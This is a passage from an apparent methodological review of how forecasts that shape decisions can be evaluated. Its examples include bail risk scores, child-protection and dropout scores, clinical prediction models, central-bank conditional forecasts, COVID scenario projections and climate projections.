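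This design needs many decision makers. In the example where long use adds 20 points, the design estimates the overall effect more accurately than randomising individual decisions only with more than about 175 of them. If long use adds 10 points, the threshold is about 833. The median trial in the review had 89.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm affects outcomes only through the decision, so their design doesn't test for a direct effect. But the same schedule could help test forecast-invariance if analysts also compared outcome rates after each action. At the hospital, the readmission rate with a visit would be 0.40 for nurses who had never seen the score, 0.37 for new users and 0.28 for experienced ones.

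## What has happened when forecasts were shown to judges, teachers, social workers and doctors?

Researchers have published the counts needed to check forecast-invariance in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. They recorded what defendants did after each kind of bail decision, both when the judge had seen a risk score and when he or she hadn't. Studies of child protection, schools and medicine rely more on assumptions about how actions relate to outcomes.

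### A risk score for judges

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides on what terms the person can go free before trial. A signature bond requires only a signed promise to return to court, while cash bail requires a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment gives the judge a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for violent crime. The assessment uses only the person's criminal history and age. Another formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

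From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the score in every case but showed it only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, with a year of follow-up. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score and in 705 of 948 cases with it. Their counts give these outcome rates:

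| Decision | Missed court, no score | Missed court, score shown | New crime, no score | New crime, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 218 of 705 (31%) | 221 of 705 (31%) | 30% | 29% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 42 of 132 (32%) | 45 of 130 (35%) | 30% | 31% |
| Cash bail over $1,000 | 16 of 106 (15%) | 16 of 113 (14%) | 13% | 15% |

The rates of missed court dates after each decision hardly differ. For signature bonds, the 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 4.5. For the larger cash bail, it runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 7, which is wide for a rate of about 15 percent. The comparison also pools all scores, so opposite effects of high and low scores on defendants could cancel out.

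The same counts can be used for a small test of the transfer formula. Suppose a forecaster had published the missed-court rate for each of the three decisions, using the cases without the score. The Brier loss in those cases would have been 0.2045. Reweighting them to match the decisions the judge made with the score gives a predicted loss of 0.2039, and the actual loss was 0.2057. The difference could easily be due to chance.

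The judge's overall mix of decisions barely changed when the formula's recommendations were provided, but who got cash bail did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's decisions with those recommendations. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52 percent after seeing it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11 percent after seeing it. Overall, the judge agreed with the formula 5.6 percentage points more often when given the printed recommendation.

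Moving visits to different patients changed both readmission rates at the hospital that replaced its nurses' judgement with a lottery, but moving cash bail to different people in Dane County had no visible effect of this kind. The final report on the whole Dane County trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), suggests why. Showing the score cut the use of signature bonds from 58 to 45 percent among people with a new-crime score of 5, yet 28 percent of all cases with the score involved a new crime, compared with 27 percent of those without it.

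Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations, that the score separated risky people from safe ones rather poorly and that bail had little effect on what people did. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would behave badly on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that figure holds for people with a score of 5, moving 13 percent of them to cash bail would reduce their rate of new crime by only about 0.65 percentage points.

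Under both explanations, the stable rates in the table give less reason to expect stable rates in another court. A score that sorted people well would change the mix of people receiving each decision much more, so outcome rates could shift even if the score had no direct effect on anyone.

### Other routes from the score to the defendant

Imai and colleagues assume that the score affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. They find this reasonable because a defendant wouldn't care, and might not even know, whether the judge had seen a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the same assumption and call the experiment single-blinded.

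Their main result depends on it. They ask whether the score helped the judge identify people who would misbehave on a signature bond, which nobody can observe for people who got cash bail. Case numbers divided the defendants more or less at random, so the share who would miss court on a signature bond should be the same whether or not the judge saw the score. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes this unknown share, and the difference depends only on people who got a signature bond. By the counts in the table, showing the score raised the judge's error rate for missed court dates by about 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 4 points.

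The subtraction fails if the score itself changes how people behave on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who tells the defendant about the recommendation. Someone who hears that a formula classified them as high-risk might take more care to come to court, or might give up on the process.

Imai and colleagues name a different violation, which is that the score may influence the conditions a judge attaches to release. In an earlier version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues list monitoring, drug testing and orders to stay away from someone as conditions, but leave them all out of the analysis. The omission matters because, according to Griffin and colleagues, the formula also makes a recommendation about supervision. "Signature bond" in the records may therefore mean a promise to return in one case and a promise plus regular check-ins in another.

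Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the score too. A defence lawyer who saw a high score could have warned the client about missing court, and records of the judge's decision would not include that conversation.

The instrumental inequality is a weak test here. Its largest sum for signature bonds and missed court dates is 0.75, well below the limit of 1. But the judge gave signature bonds to about three quarters of defendants in both groups. If the judge chose who got them without regard to risk, the test could detect a direct effect only if it were at least about 34 percentage points.

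The judge also had other evidence about risk, including a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes the defendant's job and family ties. This evidence could influence both the bail decision and the defendant's later behaviour. For some of their estimates, Imai and colleagues have to assume that no evidence missing from the data influenced both, and they check how sensitive the results are to this. The simple comparison of decisions and outcomes with and without the score doesn't require that assumption.

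The deployment has also changed since the trial. A county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 judges would get the score for every eligible defendant in custody. Raji and Liu's models suggest that showing judges the score in every case, rather than half, could change how much they rely on it.

### Which families to investigate

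When an action affects outcomes more than bail did, changing who receives it can make a visible difference. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, found such a difference at a child-protection agency in Colorado. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect.

Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a random group of households, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It didn't use the new allegation. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again, so the teams never saw scores for control families during the trial.

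The teams noted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. With the score, they investigated about the same share of families, but more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six hospital measures associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent, although Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance.

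Access to the score therefore improved outcomes. We can't infer from this whether access changed the effect of an investigation, because the trial randomised access and left the decision to investigate to the teams. The raw outcome rates after each decision can't show this either. Suppose 30 of 100 reported children are in danger, and an investigation lowers their chance of injury from 0.2 to 0.1. The other children have a 0.02 chance of injury whether or not they are investigated. The agency can investigate 30 children. Without the score, it picks 12 who are in danger, and with the score, it picks 18.

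| | Injury rate if investigated | Injury rate if not investigated | Expected injuries per 100 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 5.2% | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| With the score | 6.8% | 5.1% | 5.6 |

Injuries fall overall but become more common among the investigated children, because the teams now choose children in more danger. An analyst who saw only the figures for investigated children might conclude that investigations had become less effective.

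Better evidence comes from who could see the score. The agency showed it only at the morning meeting, to the people deciding whether to investigate. Families the teams chose not to investigate often never learned that someone had reported them, so the score could hardly have affected them directly. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that investigators behaved differently, and they attribute the better outcomes to the teams' choices.

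The score did change what the teams talked about. Their notes suggest they paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that an investigator could have read these notes or attended the meeting, though they heard of no investigator who used the score on a visit. Better notes might have helped an investigator carry out a better investigation, but the records would still show the same action.

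About 170 workers took part, and the same workers handled families with and without scores. If using the tool made them better at assessing cases in general, the control group would also have benefited somewhat, and the trial would understate the effect of introducing the tool.

The score's accuracy at predicting its own target is harder to transfer to other agencies. The tool gave a child with a score of 20 a 48 percent chance of removal to foster care. The agency decides whether to remove a child, normally after an investigation, so the 48 percent is a marginal forecast that averages over families the agency investigated and families it didn't. This county investigates 30 percent of its reports. An agency that investigates half, the national average, might remove more high-scoring children even if the families were identical.

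### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin gave its schools forecasts for about a decade without collecting systematic data on how the schools responded. The state's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who received a score in eighth grade. Of those labelled low risk, 97 percent graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high risk.

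These differences don't show the label's effect, so the researchers compared students on either side of a cutoff using regression discontinuity, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest for studying lenders' risk labels. A student was labeled high-risk if the score plus an error margin was below 0.785. The margin was nearly always about 0.03, so for most students the cutoff was a score of about 0.755.

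| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates are consistent with no effect. If the high-risk label really adds 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. When Perdomo and colleagues added the forecasts to a model that already had the students' other features, they again couldn't rule out that the forecasts had no effect.

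Two earlier randomised trials of school warning systems left much the same uncertainty. The larger involved 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly fewer chronically absent students, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades.

Even a precise estimate would give only the total effect of the label. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, and a school might then have offered counselling or tutoring. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded how schools responded.

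A gain of 4.8 points could therefore have had different causes. The label might have brought tutoring to an extra 24 percent of students and raised their chance of graduating by 20 points. Or the same 48 percent of students might have been tutored with either label, but tutors tried harder with those labeled high risk, so tutoring added 10 more points to their chance of graduating. Forecast-invariance could hold in the first case but fails in the second, even though the graduation rates on either side of the cutoff would be the same in both.

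A label can also do harm by itself. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student objects that listing children as high risk labels them without giving them a chance. This is one person's opinion, not evidence that the label lowered anyone's chance of graduating. But a teacher who reads the label could plausibly expect less of the student, whatever help the school provides.

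The scores were consistently too pessimistic. Among groups of students who graduated 80 percent of the time, the scores were about 0.35 for white students and about 0.6 for others. These gaps of 45 and 20 points are probably too large to be explained mainly by schools successfully helping the students they had been warned about, since even the top of the confidence interval for the cutoff estimates is 11.6 points. Those estimates apply only near the cutoff, however. Perdomo and colleagues call the pessimism benign because schools use the scores to rank students, and the ranking is roughly right. They add that comparing white students with others on the same scale would put the white students first for help even when their risk was equal.

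Such errors add a lot to the Brier loss. The expected loss is 0.3625 for these white students, including 0.2025 from divergence, and 0.20 for the others. Suppose help from schools had raised the graduation rate in both groups from 75 to 80 percent. The forecasts would have looked worse for the white students, whose expected loss would have risen by 0.015, and better for the others, whose expected loss would have fallen by 0.010.

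Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. A model that uses only facts about schools and districts picks out a group of students with a 68 percent graduation rate, compared with 61 percent for a model that also uses facts about each student. They argue that an intervention would do about as much good in either group, because neither is close to certain to graduate. This is a reasonable guess, but the state's records don't include the interventions needed to check it.

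### Accurate models that harm patients

Schools are supposed to give more help to students with poor prospects, but hospitals sometimes give less to patients with poor prospects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes mortality models that can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from patients who seem likely to die, making the forecast come true.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a hospital could cause such harm while its monitoring looked fine. Their work consists of proofs and simulations, with no patient data. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, then decides to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival from tumour growth and reserves treatment for patients with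 good forecasts. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained most.

The usual check is the AUC, which measures how well forecasts rank patients. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and survive with probability 0.7 with or without treatment. The rest survive with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not.

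| | Forecasts for slow and fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 0.7 and 0.5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 0.7 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Only slow tumours treated, model retrained | 0.7 and 0.3 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Ten more of every 100 patients die within six months, yet the AUC improves. The Brier loss stays the same because the forecast for the affected patients was 0.5. After retraining, the loss is lower than it was when everyone got treatment. The retrained model is also stable, because its low forecast for patients with fast-growing tumours keeps them untreated.

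A hospital could also make the opposite error and withdraw a model that helps patients. Suppose it starts giving a drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack and reduces their risk from 0.3 to 0.2, while an equal number of low-risk patients stay at 0.1. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60 because the two groups are now more alike. If the hospital withdrew the model because of this decline, the high-risk patients' risk would go back up to 0.3. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, an evaluator can tell from the direction of the change in AUC whether the model helped or harmed patients, but only by also knowing the old treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

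Checking calibration, the agreement between forecasts and outcome rates, would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model forecasts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 percent survive once they go untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if, for each group of patients, the treatment hasn't changed or makes no difference. In both cases, the model has been useless for deciding on treatment.

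If a model was right about each group before a change in treatment policy and is still right afterwards, each group's outcome rate hasn't changed, so any change in treatment had no effect on that rate. This result applies to marginal forecasts from a model that divides patients into two groups with different forecasts. If several finer groups shared a forecast, some patients could do better and others worse, and the model could stay calibrated on average despite having real effects. A conditional forecast for fast-growing tumours, such as "0.5 with radiotherapy, 0.3 without", would be right before and after the change in policy, and doctors could use it to decide whom to treat.

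But the hospital couldn't have learned the 0.3 from its own records, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the old policy treated everyone or no one, which leaves no overlap between treated and untreated patients. They also assume that survival given the treatment and tumour type is the same before and after deployment, so a forecast can't affect survival by discouraging patients who hear it.

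They recommend testing such a model in a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also criticise American and European drug regulators for plans that mainly monitor whether predictions stay accurate. Their simulations support this criticism, because some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects.

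### Sepsis alarms and silent tests

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a single forecast made before treatment. Some hospital models instead update their forecasts throughout a patient's stay, so a forecast can be scored even if it came too late to help. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the standard example.

An evaluation of a sepsis model has to separate forecasts made before treatment from those made after it. Suppose a model reads patients' records every hour. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the forecast rises. If 100 patients develop sepsis and the model raises an alarm for 70 of them, but 40 of those alarms come after the order for antibiotics, only 30 could have brought treatment forward.

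Dropping the late forecasts leaves patients who are harder for anyone to diagnose, because doctors tend to treat the obvious cases first. A model's performance may then drop because it had been relying on the doctors' orders, or because the remaining cases are more difficult. Early antibiotics may also stop an infection before it meets the definition of sepsis, so a correct alarm counts as a false one. Sorting forecasts by time doesn't show what would have happened without treatment.

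In a silent test, the model makes forecasts for current patients but doctors don't see them, much as the river office kept its forecasts private for a winter. Comparing a silent test with a later period of live use would mix the effect of showing the forecasts with other changes, so it is better to run both at once. The control groups in Dane County and Colorado were in effect silent tests, because software or clerks scored those cases too. In Colorado, control children with higher scores later came to more harm, so the score was informative even when no team had seen it.

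Recording treatment makes the comparison much more useful. Suppose that on the silent wards, 20 percent of patients with a certain forecast get early antibiotics. Of these patients, 30 percent deteriorate, compared with 50 percent of the rest, so 46 percent deteriorate overall. On the wards where doctors see the forecast, 80 percent get early antibiotics. If the deterioration rates with and without early antibiotics stay the same, 34 percent should deteriorate there.

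Now suppose 40 percent do. A hospital that counted only outcomes would be satisfied with the improvement from 46 to 40 percent. With the treatment records, it can see that the improvement is only half as large as expected. The extra antibiotics may be going to patients who benefit less, or nurses who trust the alarm may be checking patients less often.

### Which part of the relation changed

| Setting | Who received each action | Outcomes after each action |
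|---|---|---|
| Dane County court | Cash bail moved towards people for whom the formula recommended it | No detectable change, though the cash bail groups are small |
| Colorado child protection | Investigations moved towards children in more danger | No marked sign of different investigations, but selection can change the observed rates |
| Wisconsin schools | Unknown | Unknown |
| Radiotherapy example | The hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours | Fixed by assumption |

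There is good evidence that the score changed who received an action in the court and the child-protection agency, because both recorded their decisions and randomised access to the score. The overall mix of actions stayed almost the same in both places. An analyst who applied the transfer formula to that mix alone would have predicted no change in injury admissions in Colorado, but they fell by a fifth.

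None of these studies shows that publishing a forecast changed an action's effect on people of the same kind. This is weak evidence for forecast-invariance, because no study randomised the action as well as the forecast.

Wisconsin schools could have helped narrow the possible explanations by also recording which students received tutoring. Perdomo and colleagues could then have checked whether the high-risk label made tutoring more common at the cutoff, and whether tutored students on the high-risk side graduated more often than tutored students on the other. A difference in graduation rates between the tutored groups could still have come from schools choosing different students to tutor, so schools would also have needed to record why they chose each student.

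## How are forecasts scored when they depend on a policy path?

Economists, epidemiologists and climate scientists often make forecasts for whole societies that depend on a policy path, meaning the course that interest rates, vaccinations or emissions will take over the following months or decades. These are conditional forecasts, with the policy path as the action. A court can show its judge a risk score in every second case, but a central bank can't set two interest rates for one economy at once. Only one path occurs, and it seldom matches any that the forecasters assumed, so evaluators have to separate errors about the path from errors about its consequences.

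### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected to the way governments used statistical models to compare policies. The models described how households and firms had behaved under past policies. But people decide how much to spend or invest partly based on what they expect the government to do next. If the government changes its rule for setting policy, people may respond differently to the same measure.

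Suppose a government occasionally pays households a one-off tax rebate. Households save most of it, and consumer spending rises above its trend in the next quarter with probability 0.3. The government then promises a rebate of the same size every year. Households now count on the money, and the probability of above-trend spending after a rebate rises to 0.7. A forecast of 0.3 after a rebate was correct under the old rule, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Under the new rule its expected loss is 0.37, of which 0.16 is divergence, the squared difference between the forecast and the new probability.

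Nobody in this example reacts to a forecast. The critique becomes a problem for forecast-invariance when forecasts determine policy. If the government pays a rebate whenever the published unemployment forecast exceeds 6 percent, households can anticipate rebates, and this changes what they do when the money arrives. Forecasters could in principle restore a stable relation by recording what households expect, just as the river office could record when the crew starts work, but expectations are much harder to record.

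### Testing a relation across a change of policy

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced a term in 1983 for policy variables that escape the critique. A policy variable is super-exogenous if an analyst can estimate its relation to the outcome without modelling how the government chose the policy, and if that relation stays the same when the government starts choosing differently. A typical test has three steps:

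1. Model how the government sets the policy, and find the dates when its behaviour changed.
2. Model the outcome given the policy, and check whether the coefficients stayed the same across those dates.
3. Add indicators for the changes found in step 1 to the model of the outcome. If they improve its predictions even though the model already includes the policy itself, the relation has changed.

Suppose a central bank sets interest rates case by case until 1990 and by a formula afterwards. If builders start fewer houses after 1990 at the same interest rate and in otherwise similar conditions, the relation between interest rates and building did not hold under the new rule. The test needs a policy change like this because, if the bank had always followed the same formula, a constant relation would provide no evidence about what happens under a different one.

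Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence in 1995 and found very little sign that the Lucas critique mattered in practice. But in 2001, Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which it did matter, and the super-exogeneity test usually failed to detect this in samples of realistic length. So the fact that economic relations often pass such tests is only weak evidence that the relations are stable.

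### What a rate rise reveals

Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, found that professional forecasters raised their growth forecasts after the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) made surprise interest-rate increases. Standard economic models imply that growth slows after such increases. They measured each surprise by how much interest-rate futures moved in the 30 minutes around a scheduled Fed announcement.

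Their explanation is that a rate rise reveals the Fed's own forecast, so people may conclude that the economy is stronger than they thought. Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that this information effect accounts for about two-thirds of the response of real interest rates in their model, as people revise their view of the natural rate (the rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy). Tighter policy accounts for the rest.

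Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, argue that the Fed and the forecasters were responding to the same news. The forecasters' survey is monthly, so a revision reflects news from the whole month, including data released before the Fed's announcement. Good employment figures can lead forecasters to expect more growth and the Fed to raise rates by more than markets expected.

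Between 1990 and 2019, a surprise interest rate rise of one percentage point was associated with growth forecasts that were 0.33 points higher, with a standard error of 0.30. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for economic news, the same surprise was associated with forecasts that were 0.59 points lower, with a standard error of 0.26. They also asked the 52 forecasting teams in the survey how they would respond to a surprise rate rise. Of the 36 that replied, 18 said they would lower their growth forecast, 13 said they wouldn't change it, 5 said it depended on other factors, and none said they would simply raise it.

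Stock prices support the same conclusion. If a rate rise revealed good news about the economy, stocks should fall less than usual, or even rise. But in the ten months that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result, stocks fell about as much after a surprise rise of a given size as in the other months.

The evidence on forecasters' revisions therefore favours Bauer and Swanson, although they accept that a small information effect could exist and that forecasters may be too proud to admit learning from the Fed. Neither paper directly measures the effect on growth. Nakamura and Steinsson explain that the surprises are typically only about 0.05 percentage points, too small for their effect on later output to stand out from other influences.

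Invariance fails differently under the two explanations. Suppose that, with an information effect, the probability of above-trend growth the following year is 0.50 if the bank leaves rates alone. A rate rise alone would lower it to 0.40, but a surprise rise also makes firms more optimistic, which raises it to 0.55. If the bank then adopts a published formula based on public data, firms no longer learn anything from a rise, and the probability after a rise is 0.40.

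Suppose an economy has shared news, which is good or bad equally often. A rate rise always lowers the probability by 0.10, from 0.7 to 0.6 when the news is good and from 0.4 to 0.3 when it is bad. The bank at first raises rates in 80 percent of quarters with good news and 20 percent of quarters with bad news. It then adopts a rule that ignores the news.

| | After a rise, old rule | After no rise, old rule | After a rise, new rule | After no rise, new rule | Causal effect of a rise |
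|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information effect | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | changes from +0.05 to −0.10 |
| Shared news | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 under both rules |

Under the old rule, growth is more common after rate rises in both economies, so an analyst could confuse them. In the economy with shared news, the bank resembles the nurses who visited only high-risk patients. The effect of the action is stable, and an analyst who records the news can also recover a stable relation between rates and growth. In the economy with an information effect, a rate rise has a different effect under the new rule. Recording the public news doesn't help, because the analyst would need to know what people learned from each rise. Nakamura and Steinsson warn that the effects of predictable policy can't be inferred from the effects of surprises, because predictable policy contains no private information.

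A central bank that publishes its forecasts could also change how much people learn from a rate rise. The Fed publishes its policymakers' projections, but 24 of the 34 forecasters who answered this part of Bauer and Swanson's survey said they don't revise their own forecasts in response. These forecasters are professionals with their own models, though, so households and small firms might react differently.

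### Forecasts for an interest rate nobody expected

Central banks often forecast growth and inflation on the assumption that interest rates will follow a particular path, such as staying where they are. The bank may not expect rates to follow that path, but may want to avoid announcing its future decisions. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, point out that evaluators had mostly judged such forecasts as if they did not depend on an assumed path.

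Suppose a bank forecasts growth of 2.5 percent on the assumption that interest rates stay at 5 percent. It actually expects rates to rise to 6 percent, which it believes would slow growth by half a point, so its real expectation is 2.0 percent. If growth turns out to be 1.9 percent, the published forecast is too high by 0.6 points, but 0.5 points of that error come from the assumed path.

Faust and Wright test whether a bank uses what it knows efficiently. They regress its forecast errors on the gaps between the assumed and expected interest rates and on information the bank had at the time. Including the gaps accounts for the part of the error that comes from the assumed path. If the other information still helps predict the errors, the bank could have made better forecasts.

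The method requires the gaps to be modest and their effect on the forecast to be proportional to their size and stable over time. Faust and Wright think these assumptions are reasonable, but they cite evidence that the effects of interest rates in the Fed's largest economic model changed over time, and similar evidence for the Bank of England. The evaluator also has to know what rates the bank expected. One version of the test assumes that the bank expected the same rates as the futures market. The other uses the rates that actually occurred but, because the bank could not foresee them, includes only the part of the gap that was predictable at the time.

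They applied both versions to 85 Fed staff forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts from 1998 to 2003. Using market expectations, they found inefficiency in both banks' forecasts. Some rejections of efficiency were stronger than when they ignored the assumed policy path, because removing the path's effect made the remaining errors easier to analyse. Without the assumption about expectations, they found some evidence against the Fed's growth forecasts for the current or next quarter, weaker evidence against its inflation forecasts, and none against the Bank of England's forecasts.

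A bank can pass this test because its real expectation is sound, even if it misjudges the effect of interest rates. Suppose a rise to 6 percent really slows growth by only 0.1 points. The bank's expectation of 2.0 percent may still be right, but the forecast it published for a constant rate should have been 2.1 percent instead of 2.5. The regression estimates the half-point effect that the bank used and removes it, so the test doesn't detect the mistake.

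In the published version of the paper, Faust and Wright (2008) argue that poor forecasting may go undetected for longer when banks publish only conditional forecasts. They would find it easier to evaluate forecasts of what the bank really expects, but such forecasts give policymakers less help in choosing between interest rates. In *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, Clark and McCracken (2015) reported that there was still little work on methods for judging conditional forecasts, even though many central banks produced them.

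### Epidemic scenarios that resembled what happened

Epidemiologists usually distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen in a given scenario. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from several modelling teams and publicly released 14 rounds of them between February 2021 and November 2022, each covering 12 to 52 weeks. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

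Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the projections only where a scenario had resembled reality. They first removed 79 of 400 weeks because an unanticipated variant by then caused more than half of US infections. For the rest, they compared each scenario's assumptions with later data on vaccination and variants, and kept the closest scenario, or two if the data didn't show which was closest. This left 292 weeks for scoring.

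It matters that they chose scenarios for their assumptions and not for how close the forecasts came to the outcome. Suppose four scenarios give probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for an event with a true probability of 0.5. An evaluator who always picks the scenario nearest to the outcome will choose 0.8 when the event happens and 0.2 when it doesn't. The Brier loss is then 0.04 every time, although nobody can forecast such an event with an expected loss below 0.25.

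The hub's projections were ranges for weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths, so the Brier loss doesn't apply. Howerton and colleagues used the weighted interval score, where lower is also better. It adds the width of each range to a penalty for outcomes outside it. For a 95 percent range, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If the actual number is 1,300, a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 800, which is its width, while a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 4,400, which is its width of 400 plus a penalty of 4,000. The full score is a weighted average over 11 such ranges and the error of the median. It grows with the size of the epidemic, so a raw score from Vermont can't be compared directly with one from New York.

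The combined projections scored 46 percent lower for cases, 39 percent lower for hospitalisations and 58 percent lower for deaths than a simple model that kept the latest numbers constant (lower scores are better). Forecasts made only four weeks ahead did better still, with scores about a third lower for cases and half as high for deaths, but they could usually use much more recent data. The hub's 95 percent ranges contained the actual number of cases 79 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the median individual model. Increases were the hardest to predict, and the combined projections correctly predicted only 24 percent of them.

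If the models were well calibrated and the selection worked, the chosen scenarios should have scored best. Howerton and colleagues found that they did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections from less realistic scenarios or from weeks after a new variant had taken over did at least as well, so some good scores probably came from errors that cancelled out.

The largest gap in the data concerns distancing and similar measures, which the first four rounds included in their scenarios. Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to show how far people had complied, so they treated every assumed level as plausible. Yet this is the behaviour that publication is most likely to affect, because people can change their social contacts quickly after reading an alarming projection. Behaviour may also have contributed to the hub's errors in summer 2021, when its scenarios covered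 the right range for how easily Delta spread but its projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues list people's reaction to an early-summer lull among several likely causes.

The scenarios that never occurred received no score, although officials needed them to make decisions. In 2022, the hub's projections informed the decision to recommend new booster vaccines for a wide range of ages. Suppose a model had projected 1,000 deaths with a booster campaign and 1,500 without one. If the campaign went ahead and 1,000 people died, the first projection would score perfectly, but nobody could check the claim that the campaign would save 500 lives.

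### Looking only a few weeks ahead

Another approach is to forecast over a period too short for policy to change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention this as an alternative to conditional forecasts and cite Johannes Bracher and colleagues, who organised Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland in 2020. The teams forecast one to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation concentrated on the first two weeks because later changes in public health measures would affect those weeks less.

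The argument depends on delays. Suppose the government takes a week after a forecast comes out to agree on new rules. People infected just before the rules begin may need another week to develop symptoms, get a test and appear in the statistics. Reported cases in the two weeks after the forecast will then be nearly the same whatever the government decides. Deaths take longer than reported cases to reflect new infections, so a forecast of deaths can look further ahead before the decision affects the numbers.

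Scoring only short-range forecasts replaces forecast-invariance with the assumption that the forecast has no effect within the chosen period. That assumption is easier to defend for government rules than for individual behaviour, because people can start staying at home on the day they read the forecast. Short-range forecasts help hospitals plan staffing but are less useful for choosing a policy, because the forecast period ends before the policy has had much effect. A good score at two weeks is also little evidence of how well the same team would do at six months.

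### Climate projections with the wrong emissions

Climate scientists face the same problem over decades. A projection from 1988 required assumptions about emissions up to 2017, which depended on economic growth, technology and politics. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) assessed 17 projections published from 1970 onwards to judge the models' physics separately from the modellers' guesses about human behaviour.

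They did this using forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They first compared projected and observed warming over time. Then they divided warming by the change in forcing, for both the projections and the real world, and compared the two ratios. If warming is proportional to forcing, a sound model gets the ratio right even if it assumed the wrong emissions.

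Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with observations before the adjustment and 14 were after it. The best-known example is the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues, which projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred. Forcing in that scenario also grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing, so the warming per unit of forcing was only about 20 percent too high, which is within the range of uncertainty.

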